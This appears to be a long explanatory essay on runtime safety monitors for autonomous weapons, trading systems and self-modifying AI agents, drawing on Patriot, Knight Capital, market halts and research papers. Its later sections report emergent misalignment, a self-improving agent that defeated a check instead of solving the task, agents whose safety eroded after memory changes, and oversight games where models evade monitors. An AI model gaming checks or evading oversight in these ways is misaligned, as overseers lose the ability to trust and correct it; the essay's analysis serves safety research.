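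A needless stop does more harm with some weapons than others, even on the same ship. A destroyer can fire long-range interceptors first, then shorter-range missiles, and keep Phalanx for whatever gets through. If a monitor wrongly stops a long-range interceptor, the crew has other chances, but if it wrongly stops Phalanx, there may be nothing left to fire. The same monitor could reasonably have the power to stop long-range interceptors but only to raise a warning about Phalanx.

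All these rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first, the share of engagements that are wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot made about 12 engagements and shot down two friendly aircraft. If one engagement in six is wrong, 95 per cent of the same monitor's alarms will be real. So a monitor that would be a nuisance on a reliable weapon could be very valuable on an unreliable one, but a commander may not know before combat which kind he has.

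### A weapon with no safe state

Many machines have a safe state, in which they can do little harm. A lift, for example, can stop at the next floor. An air defence system under attack has no such state, because if it stops, incoming missiles get through.

Designers can look for something less drastic than a full stop:

- The monitor could limit the weapon to targets that are almost certainly missiles, going by speed and course. This protects most aircraft, but the weapon may ignore a slow drone.
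- It could stop one battery and pass its targets to a neighbour, provided there is a neighbour in range without the same fault.
- It could require an officer's approval for each shot, which works only if the officer has enough time.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, to help developers justify autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their monitor has separate guards for the machine's surroundings, its health and its behaviour, and they cover recovery actions separately. They also ask developers to list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold. An obvious defeater for an air-defence monitor is that its recovery action may be to stop firing during a raid.

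### Always and never

Nuclear weapons designers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a device that helps meet one requirement often makes the other harder to meet.

Coded locks serve the "never" requirement by preventing unauthorised use. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons there. Each lock, called a permissive action link, keeps part of the arming system disconnected until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Because the weapon is locked by default, the lock does not need to detect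 an error.

Each lock added to a weapon makes unauthorised use less likely, but also makes the weapon more likely to fail when the order is genuine. Suppose a weapon has three independent locks, and each one opens without authority once in 1,000 attempts. All three will open wrongly once in a billion attempts. But if each lock also jams once in every 1,000 genuine orders, the weapon will fail on about three in 1,000 of them.

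Officers responsible for "always" have had reason to resent such locks. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, later said that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks were installed but provided almost no protection.

A coded lock suits a weapon that is idle nearly all the time and whose wrongful use would be a catastrophe. It suits Phalanx badly, because the gun cannot wait for a code during an attack. A long-range attack drone is closer to the nuclear case. If it stays locked because a message did not arrive, its owner misses a chance to attack but does not usually lose a ship.

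### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

There are few records of automatic stops in weapons but many in stock markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Much of the selling passed through the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman, told a Senate committee that as the market reached its low, the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second while several traders sold 1,100 contracts. He said the exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed.

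The pause exists to stop a chain reaction. Many traders leave "stop orders", which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order, which pushes it down further. The chairman of the CFTC, the futures regulator, explained to Congress that the monitoring software looks for waiting orders that could set each other off and move the price beyond a limit. If it predicts such a chain reaction, it pauses the market before the reaction has run its course, so that people can place new orders.

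The official investigation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), found that selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 (quoted in Drum, *What Caused the Flash Crash*, 2010). We can't test whether prices would have recovered without the pause. But the fund whose huge automatic sale had contributed to the crash kept selling until 2:51 (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*), so the recovery did not depend on that seller stopping, which makes it more likely that the pause helped.

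After the pause, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*. According to FOW, a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45, this time in individual shares, which the E-Mini's pause did not cover. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after major news.

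Five seconds is a trivial delay for an investor. For the crew of the Gravely, it was about all the time they had left.

### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

After the 2010 crash, regulators added automatic pauses for individual shares and funds. Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that trading in a security stops for at least five minutes if the best price on offer stays at a set limit for more than 15 seconds. In the first 15 minutes of the day, the limit for the most widely traded securities was 10 per cent above or below a recent average price. For most of the rest of the day, it was 5 per cent.

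On 24 August 2015 the system halted trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that hold a collection of shares and are themselves traded like a share. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, observed that some halts came within a minute of trading opening or reopening.

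One safeguard seems to have triggered others. The New York Stock Exchange opened its shares through a partly manual process that took longer on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes after the market opened, only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies had opened. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not easily do so while many of those shares were not trading. Fund prices fell sharply, which triggered trading halts. The late openings cannot be the whole explanation, however. InvestmentNews points out that a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

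Gerig and Murphy treat a halt as a sign that a price had already moved violently, so the number of halts does not measure the harm that halting did. They found that funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to be halted as those with the smallest. But the regulators saw repeated halts as a problem worth correcting, and Markets Media describes a later rule change that should make them less frequent.

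The clearest failure was that the market-wide halt did not trigger. This separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. The official index fell by only 5.2 per cent, while a large fund that tracks it fell by 7.8 per cent. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints in part, gives the likely reason. The index still used Friday's closing price for every New York share that had not yet opened, so the delayed openings left the market-wide monitor with out-of-date data.

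An air-defence network could fail in the same way. Suppose one monitor freezes a battery's tracks because they look suspicious, and a second monitor counts tracks to check whether the network is firing too much. If the second monitor keeps using the frozen tracks, it may count too few during a raid or too many after the raid ends. Every value passed between monitors should include the time a sensor measured it.

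Exchanges have since added milder measures. Overnight, CME's share-index contracts can keep trading at a 7 per cent limit but not beyond it, and a move of 3.5 per cent within an hour triggers a two-minute pause, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. The 7 per cent limit restricts trading without stopping it, which is closer to what an air defence needs.

### Two enemies have no exchange to halt them

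A market pause stops everyone at once because every buyer and seller trades through the same computer, but in a battle each side can stop only its own weapons. A navy that pauses alone lets its opponent fire without being fired on. If the opponent also stops firing, the navy can't tell whether the opponent has paused or is reloading. Both navies might be better off if both paused, but neither wants to pause first.

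A navy can still pause part of its force on its own. Suppose its drone boats keep shooting down incoming missiles but wait ten minutes, or for an officer's approval, before they attack the boat that fired. This would interrupt a flash war, which continues only if both sides strike back automatically. But a real attacker would have ten minutes in which nobody shoots at him. A navy might accept that for unmanned boats, because it would lose equipment and not sailors. It would be much less willing to do so for a destroyer with 300 people on board.

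States have so far relied on agreements between people. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires their warships to keep clear of one another, avoid simulated attacks and use agreed signals. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and areas that such systems would not enter. No two rival powers are publicly known to have agreed on an automatic pause.

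Rules like those of 1972 take effect before anyone fires, so they need no time during a crisis. A hotline takes minutes at best, because someone has to write a message, translate it and get it to a person with authority. The message would arrive too late for the first exchange of fire between two groups of drone boats, but it could still help prevent a second if the boats on both sides had orders to wait.

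## Can a monitor keep up with a machine that changes?

Engineers approve a monitor after testing it with one version of a machine, but the machine usually changes before long. Supporters of runtime assurance argue that a good monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can change the controller and keep the monitor. How far that is true depends on what has changed and what the monitor measures.

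### Four kinds of change

An armed force may update only part of a fleet. A machine may keep learning while in use. Programmers may install code that an AI tool wrote. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, may rewrite its own code or the notes it keeps as memory.

| Change | Example | Known in fielded weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Update that reaches part of a fleet | Some batteries run new software while others run the old | Yes. In 1991 the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran ten days after its release |
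| Learning during use | A recognition program adjusts its template of a tank from what its camera records | No public evidence, only experiments |
| Code written by AI tools | A language model rewrites part of a tracking program | The Pentagon allows it, but has not published which weapons contain it |
| Agent that rewrites itself | A program edits its own tools, then uses them to edit itself again | Research only, mostly on programs that write software |

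People choose to install an update or AI-written code, so they can test it first. A machine that learns during use or rewrites itself is self-modifying, and its changes may take effect before anyone has looked at them.

The public evidence about weapons that learn while in use is old. A February 2016 commentary on the Oxford Politics Blog reported no known examples in combat, and Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey found such learning only in experiments. These weapons may exist by now, since governments might not announce them. But an army can get much of the benefit by retraining its software at base and sending it out as an ordinary update.

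The Oxford commentary argues that nobody can adequately test a weapon that keeps learning, because it keeps developing new abilities. It describes Gaak, a small robot in a 2002 experiment at a science centre in Yorkshire. Left alone for 15 minutes, Gaak followed a barrier until it found a gap, then crossed a car park to the M1 motorway, where a driver nearly hit it. The escape shows that the people in charge had relied on a barrier they had not fully checked, but it doesn't show that learning was the cause, since a robot with fixed rules could also find a gap.

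Partial updates are likely in a large fleet, even with ordinary technology. If a technician misses one copy in 100, the chance that at least one copy keeps the old software is 8 per cent with eight copies and 87 per cent with 200. A second person who catches nine out of ten misses would lower the chance for 200 copies to 18 per cent.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, an incomplete software update cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order penalising the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

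Knight's router took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its old functions, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to tell it when an order was complete. The accident developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
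2. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
3. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
4. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
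5. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth took the flag in its old sense, started Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.
6. While searching for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

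Knight did have monitors. The e-mails gave almost an hour and a half's warning, and when the market opened senior staff could see a large position building up on a monitoring screen. But the screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits, ran late when trading was heavy and could not stop the router. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares collected, but trading continued after the account passed it.

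An automatic stop at that limit would have kept Knight's unintended positions much smaller. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. If those positions grew steadily and all passed through the account, it exceeded the $2 million limit in less than a second. A limit 100 times as high would have stopped trading after about 80 seconds.

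Knight's removal of the new code shows the risk of any monitor that responds to trouble by restoring an earlier version. The earlier version was safe only while the flag had its earlier meaning. An air defence system could have the same problem if a message code meant "hold fire" to the new software and "engage" to the old. A backup controller avoids this only if engineers keep testing it against the rest of the system, which Knight had not done with Power Peg since 2005.

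### Training that changes unrelated behaviour

An experiment on language models gives engineers a reason to retest more than the function they changed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not point them out. On a small set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that said AI should rule over people. The original model almost never gave such answers.

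*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in the control conditions, where the training code was secure or the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So neither further training nor exposure to insecure code was enough by itself to cause the effect. It was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model in which it was much weaker.

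Later work strengthened the finding but also made it less alarming. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported bad answers in as many as half of cases, depending on the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. This correction requires little training, but someone has to notice the problem first.

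The experiment shows that a narrow change to a learned model can alter behaviour that nobody thought to retest. Engineers who retrained a recognition program on a new type of drone, for example, would need to check that it still recognised airliners. The experiment doesn't predict how a weapon would behave, because image-recognition software doesn't generate opinions about who should rule.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

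In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change would be an improvement. Such proofs can't be obtained in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The experiment began with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked one of the existing agents, which analysed its own failures, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its code. The new version then attempted a set of programming tasks. The system kept every version that still worked and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes led to a better one later.

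The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. In a comparison run, an agent that never changed did all the rewriting, and progress slowed early. This suggests that the agents in the main run were also getting better at improving themselves.

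The language model stayed the same throughout a run, so all the gains came from changes to the code around it, including better editing tools and a step that made several attempts and chose the best. When Zhang and colleagues connected the finished agent to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19 per cent with the same model. An inspector who had approved the language model and then checked only that it had not changed would have missed all of these changes.

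Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in an isolated environment with time limits, recorded every change and found no sign of harmful behaviour in the main runs. But they warn that a system selected only for its test score could acquire weaknesses that the test does not measure, and amplify them over many rounds. In a side experiment, one version achieved a high score by defeating a check instead of solving the problem the check was meant to measure. A single run took about two weeks and produced nearly six versions a day. At that rate, the system would produce 57 more versions during a ten-day legal review, the Pentagon's new target for counter-drone weapons.

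The agents still could not change some parts of the process, such as how the system chose among them. Researchers have since loosened such restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a task, leaving no pause between versions for testing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, another system from 2026, whose procedure for making changes can itself be changed. All of these are laboratory systems, and nobody has reported one in a weapon.

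### Agents that "misevolve"

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from self-improving agents that nobody had attacked or deliberately trained to behave badly. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task).

In the memory test, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. In the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to improve its coding score. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful programs, before and after the changes, and tried a simple remedy for each:

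| What changed | Result | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies were two extra instructions for the agent, one to treat its memories as references rather than rules and the other to consider safety when combining answers. Both helped, but neither fully restored the agent's original behaviour.

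The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and chose the best. It tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes also the most dangerous. As in Leveson's examples, the problem came from combining parts that each worked as intended.

Shao and colleagues also gave agents two similar tasks in a row, so that they could write a tool for the first and reuse it for the second, where it might be unsafe. Across eight language models, an average of 65.5 per cent of the cases ended unsafely. The test had only 25 cases, and another language model judged the results, so the percentage is rough.

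How well retesting works depends on how suddenly a machine's behaviour changes. When models trained themselves on tasks they had invented, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent changed suddenly. It behaved well for 50 rounds, then gave an unreasonable customer a refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was giving refunds freely. Regular tests should reveal a gradual decline before it goes far. But if behaviour can change after a single event, a weapon retested monthly will operate for an average of two weeks after the change before anyone finds out.

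None of these agents controlled a weapon, and refusing to write harmful code is very different from holding fire. The results are most relevant to systems built around a language model that keeps notes on past operations, such as a planning assistant at a headquarters. Such an assistant might learn from its commanders' praise to treat quick recommendations as good ones.

### Why a monitor of outputs can survive the change

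A monitor can examine a machine's inner workings or its behaviour. A simple internal check calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. A more ambitious check looks for patterns of activity in a neural network that usually accompany a certain error.

Comparing fingerprints would have exposed Knight's eighth server in seconds. But a fingerprint only shows that the code has changed, not whether the change is dangerous. The comparison works well for a machine that should stay the same between approved updates, but a machine that keeps learning would trigger alarms constantly. A monitor that looks for patterns of activity can fail after retraining, because the same error may produce a new pattern and the old pattern may no longer mean anything.

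A monitor that checks whether a drone is about to cross a boundary has neither problem, because the drone's position, speed and turning ability don't depend on what kind of program planned the route. For the same reason, Tsai and Hariri could use a monitor they had built for a conventional driver on a learned one. Comparing the orders that entered Knight's router with the orders that left it would also have worked, whichever version was running. The SEC criticised Knight for not having this check.

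The monitor still has to check the right output. Knight limited the price of its orders, but the limit did not apply to those 212. Even if it had, it would not have detected that the router was filling them again and again.

A monitor's measured miss rate may no longer hold after the machine it checks changes, even if the monitor's rule still does. Suppose a recognition program makes 100 errors a year, and a monitor that checks speed and altitude catches 90 of them. Engineers use those 90 to retrain the program, which then makes only ten errors that the monitor can catch but still makes the ten that it can't. The monitor now misses half of all errors, although no more get through than before. Anyone who still assumed a miss rate of one in ten would expect two errors a year to get through instead of ten.

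### How change can defeat it

An output monitor covers only the actions its designers knew about. Suppose a monitor on a drone boat checks the boat's position and counts its missiles. An update then lets the boat send target tracks to other boats. A false track could now cause another boat to fire at the wrong target. The monitor would miss this even while working correctly, because its own boat stayed inside its area and fired nothing. One protection is to list the permitted actions and block all others, so that the boat cannot use a new ability until someone has approved it and extended the monitor to cover it.

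The monitor also fails if the machine can alter what the monitor relies on. If the two share memory, a fault in the machine may overwrite the monitor's limits. If the machine supplies the position data, a change to its navigation software can mislead the monitor. An agent that is allowed to edit any file on a computer can also edit the monitor's files. Knight's counter, for example, was part of the router, so engineers reorganising the router could disable it without realising that nothing else made Power Peg stop.

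Monitors need updates too, for example when a boat gets a faster engine and needs more room to stop. These updates can contain faults or miss part of the fleet. If the engine is installed before the monitor is updated, the boat may also run for a while under the old limits, so it is safer to install the stricter limits first.

### Who checks the last monitor?

If every machine needs a monitor and every monitor is a machine, the series never ends. Each added monitor needs a monitor of its own, and two monitors that check each other can still fail from a shared cause. The series can end only at a component that people trust for some reason other than being monitored.

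Engineers who want to end it in software propose a small core that they have formally verified and write-protected. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot show. Write protection means that the running system cannot alter the core, so changing it might take a technician with physical access. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest giving self-improving agents an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the agent and halt it.

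This is practical because the core is small. At the lowest error rate that Scharre cites, a core of 10,000 lines would contain about one error, compared with 2,000 in the F-35's software. The operating-system kernel seL4, which controls what each program on a computer may use, is about that size. Proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At the same pace, the F-35's code would take 40,000 person-years.

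DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers verified only some of its software and used seL4 to divide the mission computer into compartments, so that a program in one could affect another only through permitted channels. Professional attackers then started with control of one compartment and failed to break out of it.

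*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight in Arizona in February 2017, in which a helicopter flew itself around hills with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue software in a camera and a virus from a maintenance memory stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the pilot never touched the controls.

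The test involved hacking, but the result also applies to faults, because a compartment that contains a deliberate attack should also contain a program that has changed by accident. The evidence is limited to one aircraft and a limited set of attacks. The proof assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe, and it covers only whether programs are isolated from each other, not whether their judgements are right. A verified core can stop a targeting program from altering the launch counter, but not from mistaking an airliner for a bomber.

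A proof also can't correct a wrong specification, like the one behind the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, and write protection makes such a mistake harder to repair. If Patriot's clock error had been in a write-protected core, installing the correction would probably have taken even longer. The core should therefore contain only rules that seldom need to change, such as a maximum number of shots.

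### Chains of weaker overseers

A verified core cannot judge complicated decisions, so some AI researchers hope to use a chain of overseers. A trusted but weaker system checks one that is slightly stronger. If the stronger system passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would work.

Researchers treated oversight as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to catch it. They then measured how skill at each game changed with a model's general ability. Skill stayed flat among the weakest models, rose through a middle range and levelled off among the strongest.

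From these curves they calculated how often a chain would succeed when the final system was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The chances fell further when the final system was even stronger. These chances were calculated from a model rather than measured in a working chain. The calculations assume that a single rating can describe general ability, that a system which passes one check can be trusted to carry out the next, and that the games resemble real oversight.

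A simplified calculation shows why the number of steps matters. If catching a mistake is easier than hiding one, the overseer has an advantage of *a* points. With a gap of *g* points, its chance of success is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*g* − *a*)/400))

Suppose the advantage is 400 points at every step and the chain has to cover a total gap of 400:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
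|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Splitting the gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but it also adds more steps that can go wrong. In this example, two steps work best, and eight work worse than one. If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap never helps. One step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and two steps succeed 6 per cent of the time.

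One failure can break a chain of this kind, because trust in each overseer depends on the one before it. But if several layers all watch the same machine, any one of them may catch what the others missed. The games also had an opponent who was trying to win. A coding fault involves no deliberate attempt to evade detection, so the percentages are probably too pessimistic for ordinary malfunctions. They are a better guide to a machine that works around its safeguards.

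### What the Pentagon requires after a change

After any change to a weapon that has passed its first operational tests, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They must use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states (conditions or modes the system can be in). Each new state needs its own tests. If a change alters which states can follow which, testers may have to test the whole weapon again. Such a test should find a link straight from "ready" to "fire", like the one in the Patriot battery that shot down the F-18.

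These rules also cover the close-defence weapons that are exempt from senior review, though the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much extra testing most changes need. Other autonomous weapons need a new senior review if their algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The armed services must also watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that require more testing.

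The directive suits changes that arrive one at a time. A weapon that adjusted itself after every flight would have to be tested after every flight or learn only within bounds that testers had already examined. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) ask whether the Pentagon's purchasing procedures can keep pace with systems that depend on changing data and models.

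The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has had specific rules for AI-generated code since 8 September 2026, when its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect. Under the instruction, AI-generated code is "unverified input" and must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Development teams must record which models and versions they used, and they remain fully accountable for the code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads this accountability as a sign that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

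Human approval is a useful barrier if the reviewer has time to read the code. Suppose an AI tool writes 10,000 lines of safety-critical code a day and a careful reviewer can check 200 lines an hour. Reviewing each day's output would take 50 hours, or about seven people working full time. The instruction also tells teams to automate as much as possible and deliver software quickly, so reviewers may be under pressure to approve code they have only skimmed. A record of which model wrote the code would at least help engineers find every affected program if that model turned out to repeat a mistake.

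According to a Pentagon announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth issued in late September 2026 bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Officials should also reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and may grant temporary approvals if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

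Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrections removed references to a deputy general counsel and changed how officials forward their legal reviews. She reports no change to the rule on safety reviews.

The rule makes sense when nothing has changed, because a second review of an identical weapon in identical use would probably find little and could leave a base undefended. It is harder to apply to an update, because officials have to judge whether the change creates a new risk before the review that might reveal one. In 2005 Knight's engineers could have called moving the counter immaterial, because it affected a function nobody had used for two years. Running a few quick tests after every software change, and a full review whenever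 a test gives an unexpected result, would help officials make that judgement.
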